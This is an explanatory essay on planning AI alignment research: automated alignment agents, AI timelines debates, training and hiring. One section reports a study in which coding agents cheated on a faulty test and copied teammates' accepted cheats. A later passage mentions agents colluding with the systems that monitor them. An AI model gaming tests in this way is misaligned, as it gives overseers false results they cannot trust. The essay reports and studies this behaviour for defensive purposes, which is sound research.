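In a further test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data and reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result somewhat supports the plan of using each generation of AI to help align the next, but the test covered only ten known faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

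Serial depth becomes a limit again when faults take longer to appear. One agent could make 150 half-hour attempts in just over three days. If a fault showed up only after an AI system had worked for two days, 150 attempts would take one agent 300 days, or five agents in parallel 60 days. Adding agents helps less when each attempt builds on the last. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to fall behind capabilities because capability researchers usually get their results sooner.

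### When agents copy each other's cheating

The agents in both trials shared their findings, which probably helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on flattery, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%, though each figure comes from a single run. A forum is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, but it can also spread bad habits.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead. Working alone, 7% of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated. In teams, they could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of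 those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents kept cheating even when a reviewer caught the cheats. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating on the first problem was 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

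The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and every agent followed the rules on the networks' second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a higher score by chance.

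Alignment research is nevertheless a bad setting for this weakness, because its tests often measure only imperfectly what people want to know. If one agent exploits a flaw in an honesty test, hundreds could copy it, and their results would appear to a reviewer to confirm one another. A team can reduce the risk by deleting cheats from the shared record instead of marking them as rejected, and by restarting agents often. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

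### Where agents help most and people run short

The routes that gain most from agents are those with short experiments and a score that is hard to game. On the evidence so far, the main families compare roughly as follows:

| Route | What agents can do in bulk | What still takes scarce human time |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Devise and test fixes for known faults | Finding unknown faults; judging whether fixes last |
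| Evaluations | Write test cases and read transcripts | Deciding what to test, and whether the model recognised the test |
| Interpretability | Run many analyses of a model's internals | Judging whether an explanation is true |
| Oversight of stronger systems | Run experiments where the answer is known | Judging whether the results hold where it isn't |
| Mathematical theory | Prove or refute precise statements | Choosing definitions that fit real systems |

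Training methods rank first because Chen and colleagues have already shown gains there, though only for measurable faults. Theory is the hardest to rank because it could gain more than any other route if its open questions can be stated precisely, but little if most of the work is choosing the concepts.

An invented example shows why human time becomes scarcer even where agents help. A project on training methods takes 100 hours, 80 for building and running experiments and 20 for choosing the question and judging the results. A researcher who works 1,600 hours a year can complete 16 of these projects. If agents take over the 80 hours but people need another 20 to check their work, the researcher can complete 40. A conceptual project takes 20 hours of routine work and 80 of judgement. Agents save the 20 hours, but checking their work takes just as long, so the researcher still completes 16.

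All the work left in the first project is judgement or checking, so a second person with good judgement doubles its output, while an engineer who can only build experiments adds almost nothing. Companies may still need many engineers, since OpenAI's agents fail at most of the work on the systems that run its models. But a funder who expects agents to keep improving should spend less on people who carry out well-defined experiments and more on people who can design a test, notice when agents have gamed it and decide whether a result matters. Those people should also differ in training and assumptions, because agents built from the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

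## How deadlines change the best split

The thirty-researcher example had no deadline. Alignment may have one, because a method comes too late if somebody has already built an AI system that can take over. Nobody knows when that deadline is, so planners have to decide how much research to do now rather than later, and how strongly to favour projects that finish quickly. Their answers have changed since 2014, partly because the arguments have improved and partly because forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner.

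### Why Ord put general resources first

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on when work against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) does the most good. His case for waiting rests on what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to judge what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later, with better information.

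Ord gave four considerations against this. Course setting, which means finding a better direction and switching to it, helps more the earlier it happens. Self-improvement, such as a degree, brings benefits for longer if it comes early in a career. Growth turns early labour into more labour later. He thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work in future. He was least sure about the fourth, serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

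He concluded that people should first build general resources, such as money, political influence and committed supporters, because they can direct these at whatever turns out to matter. Specialised research should mostly come later. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable.

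These guesses depend on the threat being far away. Ord used a survey in which the experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, leaving 25 to 35 years. A field that grows by 20% a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 2.5 times as large in five. Growth also slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and Ord warned that growing too fast could change the movement's values or make it collapse.

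He allowed some early research for its side effects. It might show whether a risk is credible or which part of it to study, make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, or give donors and supporters something concrete. Measuring whether today's models tamper with their sensors would qualify, because the result could change which routes people work on.

### Why little time makes each researcher count for more

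In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that uncertainty about the deadline strengthens the case for research now. Only people already in the field can work on a threat that arrives in five years, while many others will get the chance to work on one that arrives in fifty.

His argument uses a rule for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose that solving alignment could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 person-years, and that the answer is equally likely to lie in each tenfold step of that range. The chance that x person-years will be enough is then

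ln(x/100) ÷ ln(1,000)

A thousand person-years of work give a one-third chance of success, and ten thousand give two-thirds. The gain from one more person-year is the slope of this curve, about 0.145/x, where x is the number of person-years that people will work anyway. One more person-year therefore adds 0.0145 percentage points if x is 1,000, and a tenth of that if x is 10,000.

Early deadlines leave less time for work, so preparing for them warrants more effort than their probability alone suggests. This rule fails when the remaining work must be done in sequence. It also assumes that planners are very unsure how difficult the problem is. Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions could change substantially if returns diminished at a different rate.

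### Two models with opposite answers

Cotton-Barratt called AI "soon" if it arrived within twenty years of 2015 and "later" if it arrived in the five decades after that. For the direct value of research, he compared the two like this:

value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here S stands for soon and L for later. For each scenario, p is its probability, n is how relevant present work will be to it after allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total work people will do before its deadline. The last ratio is inverted because of the 1/x rule.

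His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially. If somebody raises the total done so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher at every later date. Under the logarithmic rule a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, which means that the extra years no longer count against the later scenario. What matters is the probability of each scenario and the work already done on it, h, because one more researcher is a larger percentage of a small total:

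value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (h_L ÷ h_S)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs, with eight estimates of the probabilities and five of everything else.

| Input | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4 | 30 |
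| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1 | 10 |

With the medians, the direct value is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

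Changing one estimate can reverse either answer. If the later scenario will get only 1.4 times as much work, the direct value drops to 0.46. If people have already done ten times as much work on the later scenario, the growth model gives 2.2. When every input is set to its extreme, the direct value ranges from 0.12 to 153.

Averaging r can also mislead. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the correct input to the model is the average of 1/r, which differs from 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose the early scenario will get 1,000 person-years and the later one is equally likely to get 2,000 or 18,000. The later average is 10,000, which gives the ratio of 10 in the table. But the 2,000 case contributes nine times as much to the average of 1/r as the 18,000 case, so the correct ratio is 3.6. This reduces the advantage of early work from 3.3 to 1.2.

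Cotton-Barratt thought neither scenario was orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also wanted somewhat more work on the scenario in which AI arrives early. He saw embarrassment as one obstacle, because if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will very probably look foolish, even if the choice was right.

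### Three dates and two kinds of resource

The inputs date from 2015, and his "soon" covered everything up to 2035. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a research note, compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, it estimates "leverage", the good that someone's work would do if that date were correct, regardless of how likely the date is.

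The leverage of work on preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Forethought thinks most discussions leave out the second factor. Two of its contributors separately estimated the chance that a world without a takeover would also avoid extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures to reflect well or to reconcile different values. One estimated 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their estimates differ widely, but both contributors rate the 2035 scenario as more valuable than the 2027 one, by 29% and 54% respectively.

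A fast transition in 2027 scored lower mainly because a few people might seize power, and 2045 scored lower mainly because China and other authoritarian governments might have more influence. The figures are fragile. The first contributor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, and Forethought says the same people might have ranked 2027 highest on another day.

The comparison still implies that someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if the date is 2035 should prepare for 2027 instead only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. If the date is 2027, there would be few such people and no time to train more, so each would make a large difference.

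Forethought advises funders, by contrast, to concentrate on deadlines closer to 2035. It doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and new staff need time to learn. By 2035 a funder could have built up several organisations. AI progress might also be slower by then, which would give funders longer to pay for research by AI systems that are about as capable as people and still under control. Funders' resources might also grow. Forethought reports growth of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, and at that rate eight more years would multiply resources by two to six.

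Which scenario a researcher should prepare for depends on its probability as well as her leverage in it. Suppose she could reduce the risk of takeover by twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, but a future without takeover is worth 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario. Her leverage is then a third higher for 2027. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, however, preparing for 2035 has 1.5 times the expected value. For someone with the same skills who thought the two dates equally likely, preparing for 2027 would have the higher expected value.

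### Ord and Greenblatt on broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026, arguing that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold either short or long timelines and that planners should instead spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he kept that date in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between about three and more than a hundred years from now. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress, so for him its arrival is the deadline for alignment.

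Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he worries that people who already work on AI safety are overcommitting to that scenario. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. Wiblin reports that Ord thinks such a project could easily be the better choice even if it lost half its value, when it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Ord's examples of projects that may be worth the wait include new research fields, organisations and alternatives to current alignment methods. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

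Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had recently raised his estimate for the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, after seeing models complete programming projects that would take people months.

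The probabilities explain only part of the disagreement. A five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's figures and 50% on Greenblatt's, a 1.6-fold difference, and many good projects would still be worth doing after a reduction of that size. The figures also refer to different milestones, since AI might automate AI research some time before it could take over. Greenblatt relies more on leverage. He thinks researchers can aim their work better at a near future that resembles the present, that fewer people are working on early scenarios, and that riskier scenarios offer more risk to remove.

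That last claim depends on how bad the early scenarios are. If a piece of work improves the odds of success by a tenth, a 50% chance rises by 2.4 percentage points, but a 5% chance rises by only 0.5. Someone who thinks a 2027 arrival would almost certainly end in disaster therefore has a reason to prepare for later dates, when success is more likely. Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument depends on his views on risk.

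Cotton-Barratt's formulas help to show which kinds of work the two men's forecasts favour. Take a deadline five years away as early and one fifteen years away as later, and treat all the probability beyond five years as if it fell on the later date. Ord's probability ratio is then 0.25 and Greenblatt's is 1. If technical staff start at McAleese's 620 and grow by 26% a year, they do about 5,200 person-years of work in five years and 74,000 in fifteen, a ratio of 14. If staff don't grow, the ratio is 3. With the 2015 median of 1.5 for relevance, the value of work on the early deadline compared with the later one is:

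| Kind of value | With Ord's 20% | With Greenblatt's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct research, growing field | 5.3 | 21 |
| Direct research, field stays the same size | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Growth, if past work on the later deadline is 3 times as large | 0.75 | 3 |
| Growth, if past work on both is equal | 0.25 | 1 |

So even with Ord's probabilities, direct research is better aimed at the early deadline, though only slightly if the field has stopped growing, but recruitment and training are better aimed at the later one. The last row is probably closer to the present than the one above it, because many more people have prepared for early AI since 2015. In that row, recruiting for an early deadline is no better than recruiting for a later one, even with Greenblatt's forecast.

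Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over well if AI takes longer, and better than long-timelines work would if AI came sooner. A team that prepares for 2028 can start longer projects if AI hasn't arrived by then, but a team that planned on another decade would run out of time to finish its work. This is a good reason to do urgent work first, but a research field takes years to develop, and hiring more people later can't make up for those years. Another reader doubted that short-timelines work is so harmless, because AI companies have used the same reasoning to justify building more powerful systems.

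Greenblatt was most sympathetic to a different objection, that much of the work should aim to improve the future if there is no takeover, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. Forethought tentatively holds that view. It matters little for choosing among alignment routes, but it could lead a funder to move money out of alignment altogether.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Ord gave his interview four months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz's account of METR's report, even Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of METR's estimate.

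In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to AI speeding up progress as much as they now think it has. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says that without a slowdown he sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

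Others read the evidence differently. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters rely on benchmarks made of tidy tasks, while real work inside companies is much messier. It also reports that in OpenAI's records of its agents' work, the length of tasks completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Ord expects a longer wait, partly because chips and training data are limited and because it is hard to train AI on work that can't be checked automatically.

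Both sides have evidence from inside AI companies, but of different things. METR estimated how fast the whole research effort is moving, and a company can speed up a good deal with agents that still fail at most long tasks. A 2027 date deserves more weight than it did in the summer. But a forecast that moves by a year or more in three months is a poor basis for planning around a single date, especially for programmes that take two years to produce a researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below even. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback for a later arrival.

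### Training that pays off in time

Deadlines affect training more than research, because trainees may produce little until they finish. The table shows how long someone who starts training in December 2026 could work after finishing and before each of three possible deadlines, assuming the doctorate takes five years.

| Training | Deadline at end of 2027 | End of 2031 | End of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
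| Four-month fellowship | 8 months | 4 years 8 months | 11 years 8 months |
| Two-year course | none | 3 years | 10 years |
| Five-year doctorate | none | none | 7 years |

A planner who thinks the three dates equally likely can expect, on average, 5.7 years of work after the fellowship, 4.3 after the two-year course and 2.3 after the doctorate. The course is then worth the wait if it makes someone at least 1.3 times as productive as the fellowship would, and the doctorate if it makes them about 2.4 times as productive. The course could easily make someone that much more productive on a route that needs mathematics few people know. The logarithmic rule raises both thresholds, because a year of work counts for more when the deadline is early and the total is small. Research that students do during a doctorate lowers the threshold for the doctorate.

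Training programmes also take time from people who could be doing research themselves. If the deadline is the end of 2027, a mentor who gives up four months to train a fellow gets at most eight months of a beginner's work in return. This could still be worthwhile if the fellow needs only an introduction to the field, as an experienced security engineer might, but much less so if the fellow is an undergraduate. Forethought likewise considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable for a 2027 deadline than for one in 2035 or 2045.

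### Research that pays off in time

For a 2027 deadline, the useful research is what existing teams can finish with the methods they have. Forethought suggests detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use. Teams could also fix known faults in current models and test the monitoring of AI agents. Cotton-Barratt advised people preparing for early AI to make definite assumptions about what it will look like, so that they solve at least some cases, even if a more general approach would be better given more time. For 2027, a natural assumption is that it will resemble current language models.

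This work may not be enough. Patel reports that Christiano expects grading models' work better and fixing models that game their rewards to help for the next few generations. Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find the rest of the solution. Checking automated alignment research is therefore one of the most urgent tasks for a 2027 deadline. People who already have good judgement have to do it, since there is no time to train others.

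A 2031 deadline leaves room for a team to try a new approach, fail and try another. It also makes it worthwhile to found an organisation or train engineers for an approach that few people work on yet. Deep theory would still be unlikely to succeed unless AI agents can take over much of the slow work, as they have for some well-stated mathematical problems.

With a deadline of 2038, founding a field or rethinking the basic concepts becomes realistic, but relying on the details of today's models becomes risky. Krakovna's 2017 list left out language models, and 2038 is further from now than 2017 is. A funder preparing for that date should put more into general theory, varied kinds of AI system and people who can change subject, and would need to start some of this now. Forethought notes that people can't always postpone long projects, such as building an AI safety community in China, without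 some loss.

Ord told Wiblin that the field should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individual researchers choose the date that suits their position. Staff at AI companies are best placed to act on the earliest. In October 80,000 Hours urged them to reconsider whether their current project was still their best opportunity, and to move immediately if it wasn't. A first-year doctoral student in learning theory can contribute less by the end of 2027 but could do a great deal by 2038, so the same advice would often be wrong for her, even if she agreed with Greenblatt's forecast.

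## Matching skills to routes

A planner who has chosen a route and a deadline still has to work out who could do the work. A single route, such as interpretability, may need people from several professions. The planner can list the tasks the route requires, name the skill each task needs, estimate how long that skill takes to learn, and find out whether people outside the field already have it.

### One route, task by task

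Research on debate between AI systems needs a surprising range of people. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, told 80,000 Hours that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where she had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found ways to win dishonestly and changed the rules to block them, until she found one she couldn't block, which is one of the main obstacles to debate. A dishonest debater could give an argument so complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, which persuaded nobody.

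Theorists then designed a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, that avoids the problem, but only under assumptions that may not hold in practice. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what is still missing. For example, one of the proofs depends on an algorithm that takes exponential time, which is far too slow for large problems. Engineers face a different difficulty. According to Irving, today's models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy breaks down.

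A plan for staffing this route might look like this:

| Task | Skill | Time to learn | Available ready-made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a protocol and prove when honesty wins | Complexity theory | About five years | Yes, in universities |
| Test the protocol on people | Experiments with human participants | One to three years | Yes, in psychology and economics |
| Train models to debate and measure the results | Machine-learning experiments | Six months or more for a good engineer | Partly |
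| Build the method into a company's training system | Production engineering | Several years | Yes, mostly inside the companies |
| Judge whether the results will hold where nobody can check the answer | Research taste and knowledge of the threat | Years | Rarely |

The six-month figure comes from a 2024 study by yams, Jones and colleagues for MATS, and the other times are rough estimates. A funder with two years could train people for the model experiments but would have to find a theorist and a production engineer who already had their skills. The last task is the hardest to staff, and without someone who can do it well, the team could spend years on the other four and learn little. The funder should therefore look for that person first.

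### Skills that several routes share

Repeating the exercise for all six families of routes shows which skills overlap. In the next table, "core" means most people on the route need the skill, and "some" means a team needs at least one person who has it. The entries are judgements, and another planner might change several of them.

| Skill | Training methods | Interpretability | Oversight of stronger systems | Evaluations | Mathematical theory | AI doing the research | Routes |
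|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | core | core | core | core | core | core | 6 |
| Designing experiments and reading statistics | core | core | core | core | – | core | 5 |
| Large-scale engineering | core | some | some | some | – | core | 5 |
| Learning theory | some | some | – | – | core | – | 3 |
| Complexity theory | – | some | some | – | core | – | 3 |
| Game theory and the design of incentives | – | – | some | – | some | some | 3 |
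| Experiments with human participants | – | – | some | some | – | – | 2 |
| Tracing computations inside a network | – | core | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Biology, chemistry or cyberattack expertise | – | – | – | some | – | – | 1 |

The theory route needs little engineering, and each of its three mathematical skills is also useful on two other routes. Complexity theorists can study when a debate protocol works and when people should trust an interpretability tool. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes a model's later behaviour, including cases where a model does well on its training objective and then acts unsafely in a new setting. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers how to stop AI agents from colluding with the system that monitors them, which matters to anyone who lets agents do research.

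Evaluations need specialists in biology or hacking. They also need people who understand the limits of human judges, because UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tests on tasks that people lack the time or expertise to assess.

The same skill name can cover very different levels of ability. In the 2024 study, yams and colleagues warn that many developers would "risk drowning" in the code of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. Putting a safety method into a product is harder still, because the method has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS later studied employers and found that companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already have. An engineer who has run experiments on small open models therefore has some of the skill in the third row, but may be years away from such a job.

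### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each. They sorted people in technical AI safety into three types by what they do best.

Iterators run experiments quickly, learning from each before starting the next. Ethan Perez is the study's main example. Connectors devise new routes by linking experiments to theory, and most can run experiments too. The study's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. The types overlap, especially among experienced people.

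Iterators were the most wanted. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to clear it. Small organisations also wanted iterators, because most had formed around one connector's idea and had little use for a second. University researchers rated connectors more highly than the others did, but they also mainly wanted iterators. Organisations began to need amplifiers badly when they reached about 20 staff. One of the study's contributors later said that many interviewees asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

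The three types also differ in how easily employers can find them. There are many amplifiers outside the field, and organisations often hire them with little background in AI safety, though too few were arriving to meet demand. Employers can recognise a promising iterator from past work or a timed programming test, but must then allow for the six months or more of further learning. They can almost never hire a connector from outside the field, because connectors develop by reasoning about AI safety for a long time and arguing with people who know it well. Most interviewees thought it took several experts weeks of conversation to recognise a good connector.

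These requests don't show which hire matters most. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the most important people the team was looking for, and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. The contributor replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. An organisation hiring one manager and ten iterators may therefore need the manager most, even though it has more vacancies for iterators.

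### What employers wanted by late 2025

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, this time including a few who work on policy. The main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others, much as Kidd had argued in his memo on research leads. Employers without time to train anyone looked for people who needed almost no supervision. Since a bad hire would waste scarce senior time, they relied heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A few large organisations could have supervised more people but didn't have permission to create the posts.

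Technical employers still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. Demand for amplifiers was also growing.

Both studies summarise employers' impressions. Neither counted hires or measured which hires led to better research. Both come from a programme that trains people for these employers, and a different 31 or 23 people might have given another ranking. The forecast about connectors deserves particular caution, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs and nobody has tested whether the 2024 report predicted well. When a reader asked, MATS replied that it had made no formal assessment but thought the three types had held up and the emphasis among them was shifting.

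The later forecast is specific enough to check. At the end of 2027, MATS could ask the same organisations how many people of each type they had hired, how many they had tried to hire, and which hires had changed the organisation's research. The last question matters most, because an employer may fill ten iterator jobs as predicted and still wish it had hired one person with a better idea.

### Why vacancies can mislead

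Employers ask for people who fit the work they already do, so a route that nobody has started has no vacancies, even if the next researcher would be most useful there.

In the thirty-researcher example, if everyone works on route A, one more person would add almost ten times as much on B as on A, but every vacancy would still be on A. A training programme based on vacancies would therefore prepare more people for A, and the new staff would eventually create more vacancies there.

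One reader of the 2024 study compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The company will answer one or none, however much the economy needs new companies. MATS accepts a version of this point in its update, saying that training people to set new agendas may help the field more than training more people for existing ones. The 2024 study says little, by design, about who was needed to found new organisations.

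Funders can reinforce the bias. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they wanted more proposals for a few established directions rather than many speculative new agendas. A connector whom no organisation would hire might then fail to get a grant too, and the absence of jobs and grants would look like a lack of demand for connectors.

Employers have some good reasons for their preferences. The 2024 study found many inexperienced people who hoped to be connectors, and one interviewee complained that plenty of people have big ideas that aren't very good. Established routes also had a lot of useful work left. The contributor who answered readers' questions thought that each interviewee's agenda could probably use more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers. If so, returns on those routes fall much more slowly than in the thirty-researcher example, and adding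 people to them is less wasteful. But the estimate is based on how many staff people said they would like, without having to commit to hiring them.

Demand can also change quickly when someone founds an organisation. McAleese's 2025 headcount included only 13 people in mathematical theory. In 2026, Irving and others from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with automated research and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Not all of them will be theorists, but a student looking at vacancies in 2025 would have had little warning of such an employer.

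Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Its founders also need an amplifier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, they are looking for an operational co-founder to help set hiring priorities, divide money among research bets and run the organisation.

A planner can correct for these gaps by first listing the skills each route would need to get started, then checking vacancies to see which people with those skills could find a job today. Anyone on a route without employers would need a grant and probably a few colleagues, and the planner should account for both before recommending the route.

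### Importing established disciplines

A funder can supply a route with a skill by training people or by persuading those who already have the skill to work on alignment. UK AISI tried the second approach with the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for each discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the agency explains that it chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

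This approach replaces several years of training with the shorter job of translating alignment problems into the terms of other fields. One problem for economists starts from a theorem that if an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that no action the worker could take would severely harm the employer. UK AISI points out that an AI system might have such an action, and asks what the best arrangement would be without that assumption. An economist can start on this question almost at once, but needs someone who knows alignment to explain why the assumption fails.

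The latest awards date from February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round paid out over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

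Two of the three projects that UK AISI described in detail clearly bring in researchers from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including to what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer what kind of model they get. The third award went to the nonprofit LawZero for Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals of its own. LawZero already worked on AI safety, so counting awards overstates how many new people the fund brought in.

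UK AISI had planned a second round of grants for summer 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who came to alignment through the first round therefore can't count on a second grant from the same fund.

The applications show that many researchers will propose alignment work if someone describes the problems in their terms and offers money. But the first assessment removed about seven in eight of them, so interest does not imply suitability. Ten months after the awards, it is too early to know whether the winners will stay in the field or go back to their old subjects when the grants end.

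OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, argued for this kind of outside research on the grounds that today's dominant methods might stop working as systems grow. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes it as saying that outside teams can explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes how another British programme, Safeguarded AI, has brought in specialists in category theory and formal verification.

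In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gives another reason to recruit excellent theorists from other fields. He thinks alignment is so young that some of its missing definitions may be fairly simple, and that someone good at inventing definitions in one field could do it in another. A newcomer might make progress in six months or a year if the mathematics turns out to be shallow, but recruiting theorists now won't help much before an early deadline if alignment needs decades of deep theory.

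Specialists may also choose alignment problems that suit their existing tools, a habit Wentworth calls streetlighting. UK AISI offered projects an experienced alignment researcher to talk to, which could reduce this risk. At two hours a week each, sixty projects would need three such researchers working full time. Importing specialists therefore also uses the time of the field's scarce supervisors, but much less per researcher than training beginners does.

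### Learning research taste

Research taste is on every route's list of skills, and employers find it the hardest to describe or teach. MATS includes in it the ability to scope a project sensibly and decide what to do first without constant guidance.

Experienced researchers broadly agree on how people acquire it. Resolution calls it tacit knowledge that comes from long experience and intensive mentoring. According to yams and colleagues, iterators develop it by running many experiments and discussing them with others, while connectors read widely and defend their ideas against regular critics. Some iterators learn quickly and others never lead a team. These observations are of people who succeeded, so they can't show how many followed the same path and failed, or whether other teaching would have worked faster.

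Training programmes' results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. At the time of the 2024 study, MATS's research phase lasted ten weeks, and its staff preferred applicants who were already 90% of the way to being useful. If its graduates have good taste, selection may explain this more than teaching does. MATS also found that participants valued seminars and reading groups less when attendance was compulsory. This helps with timetabling, but their ratings don't show whether the sessions improved their judgement.

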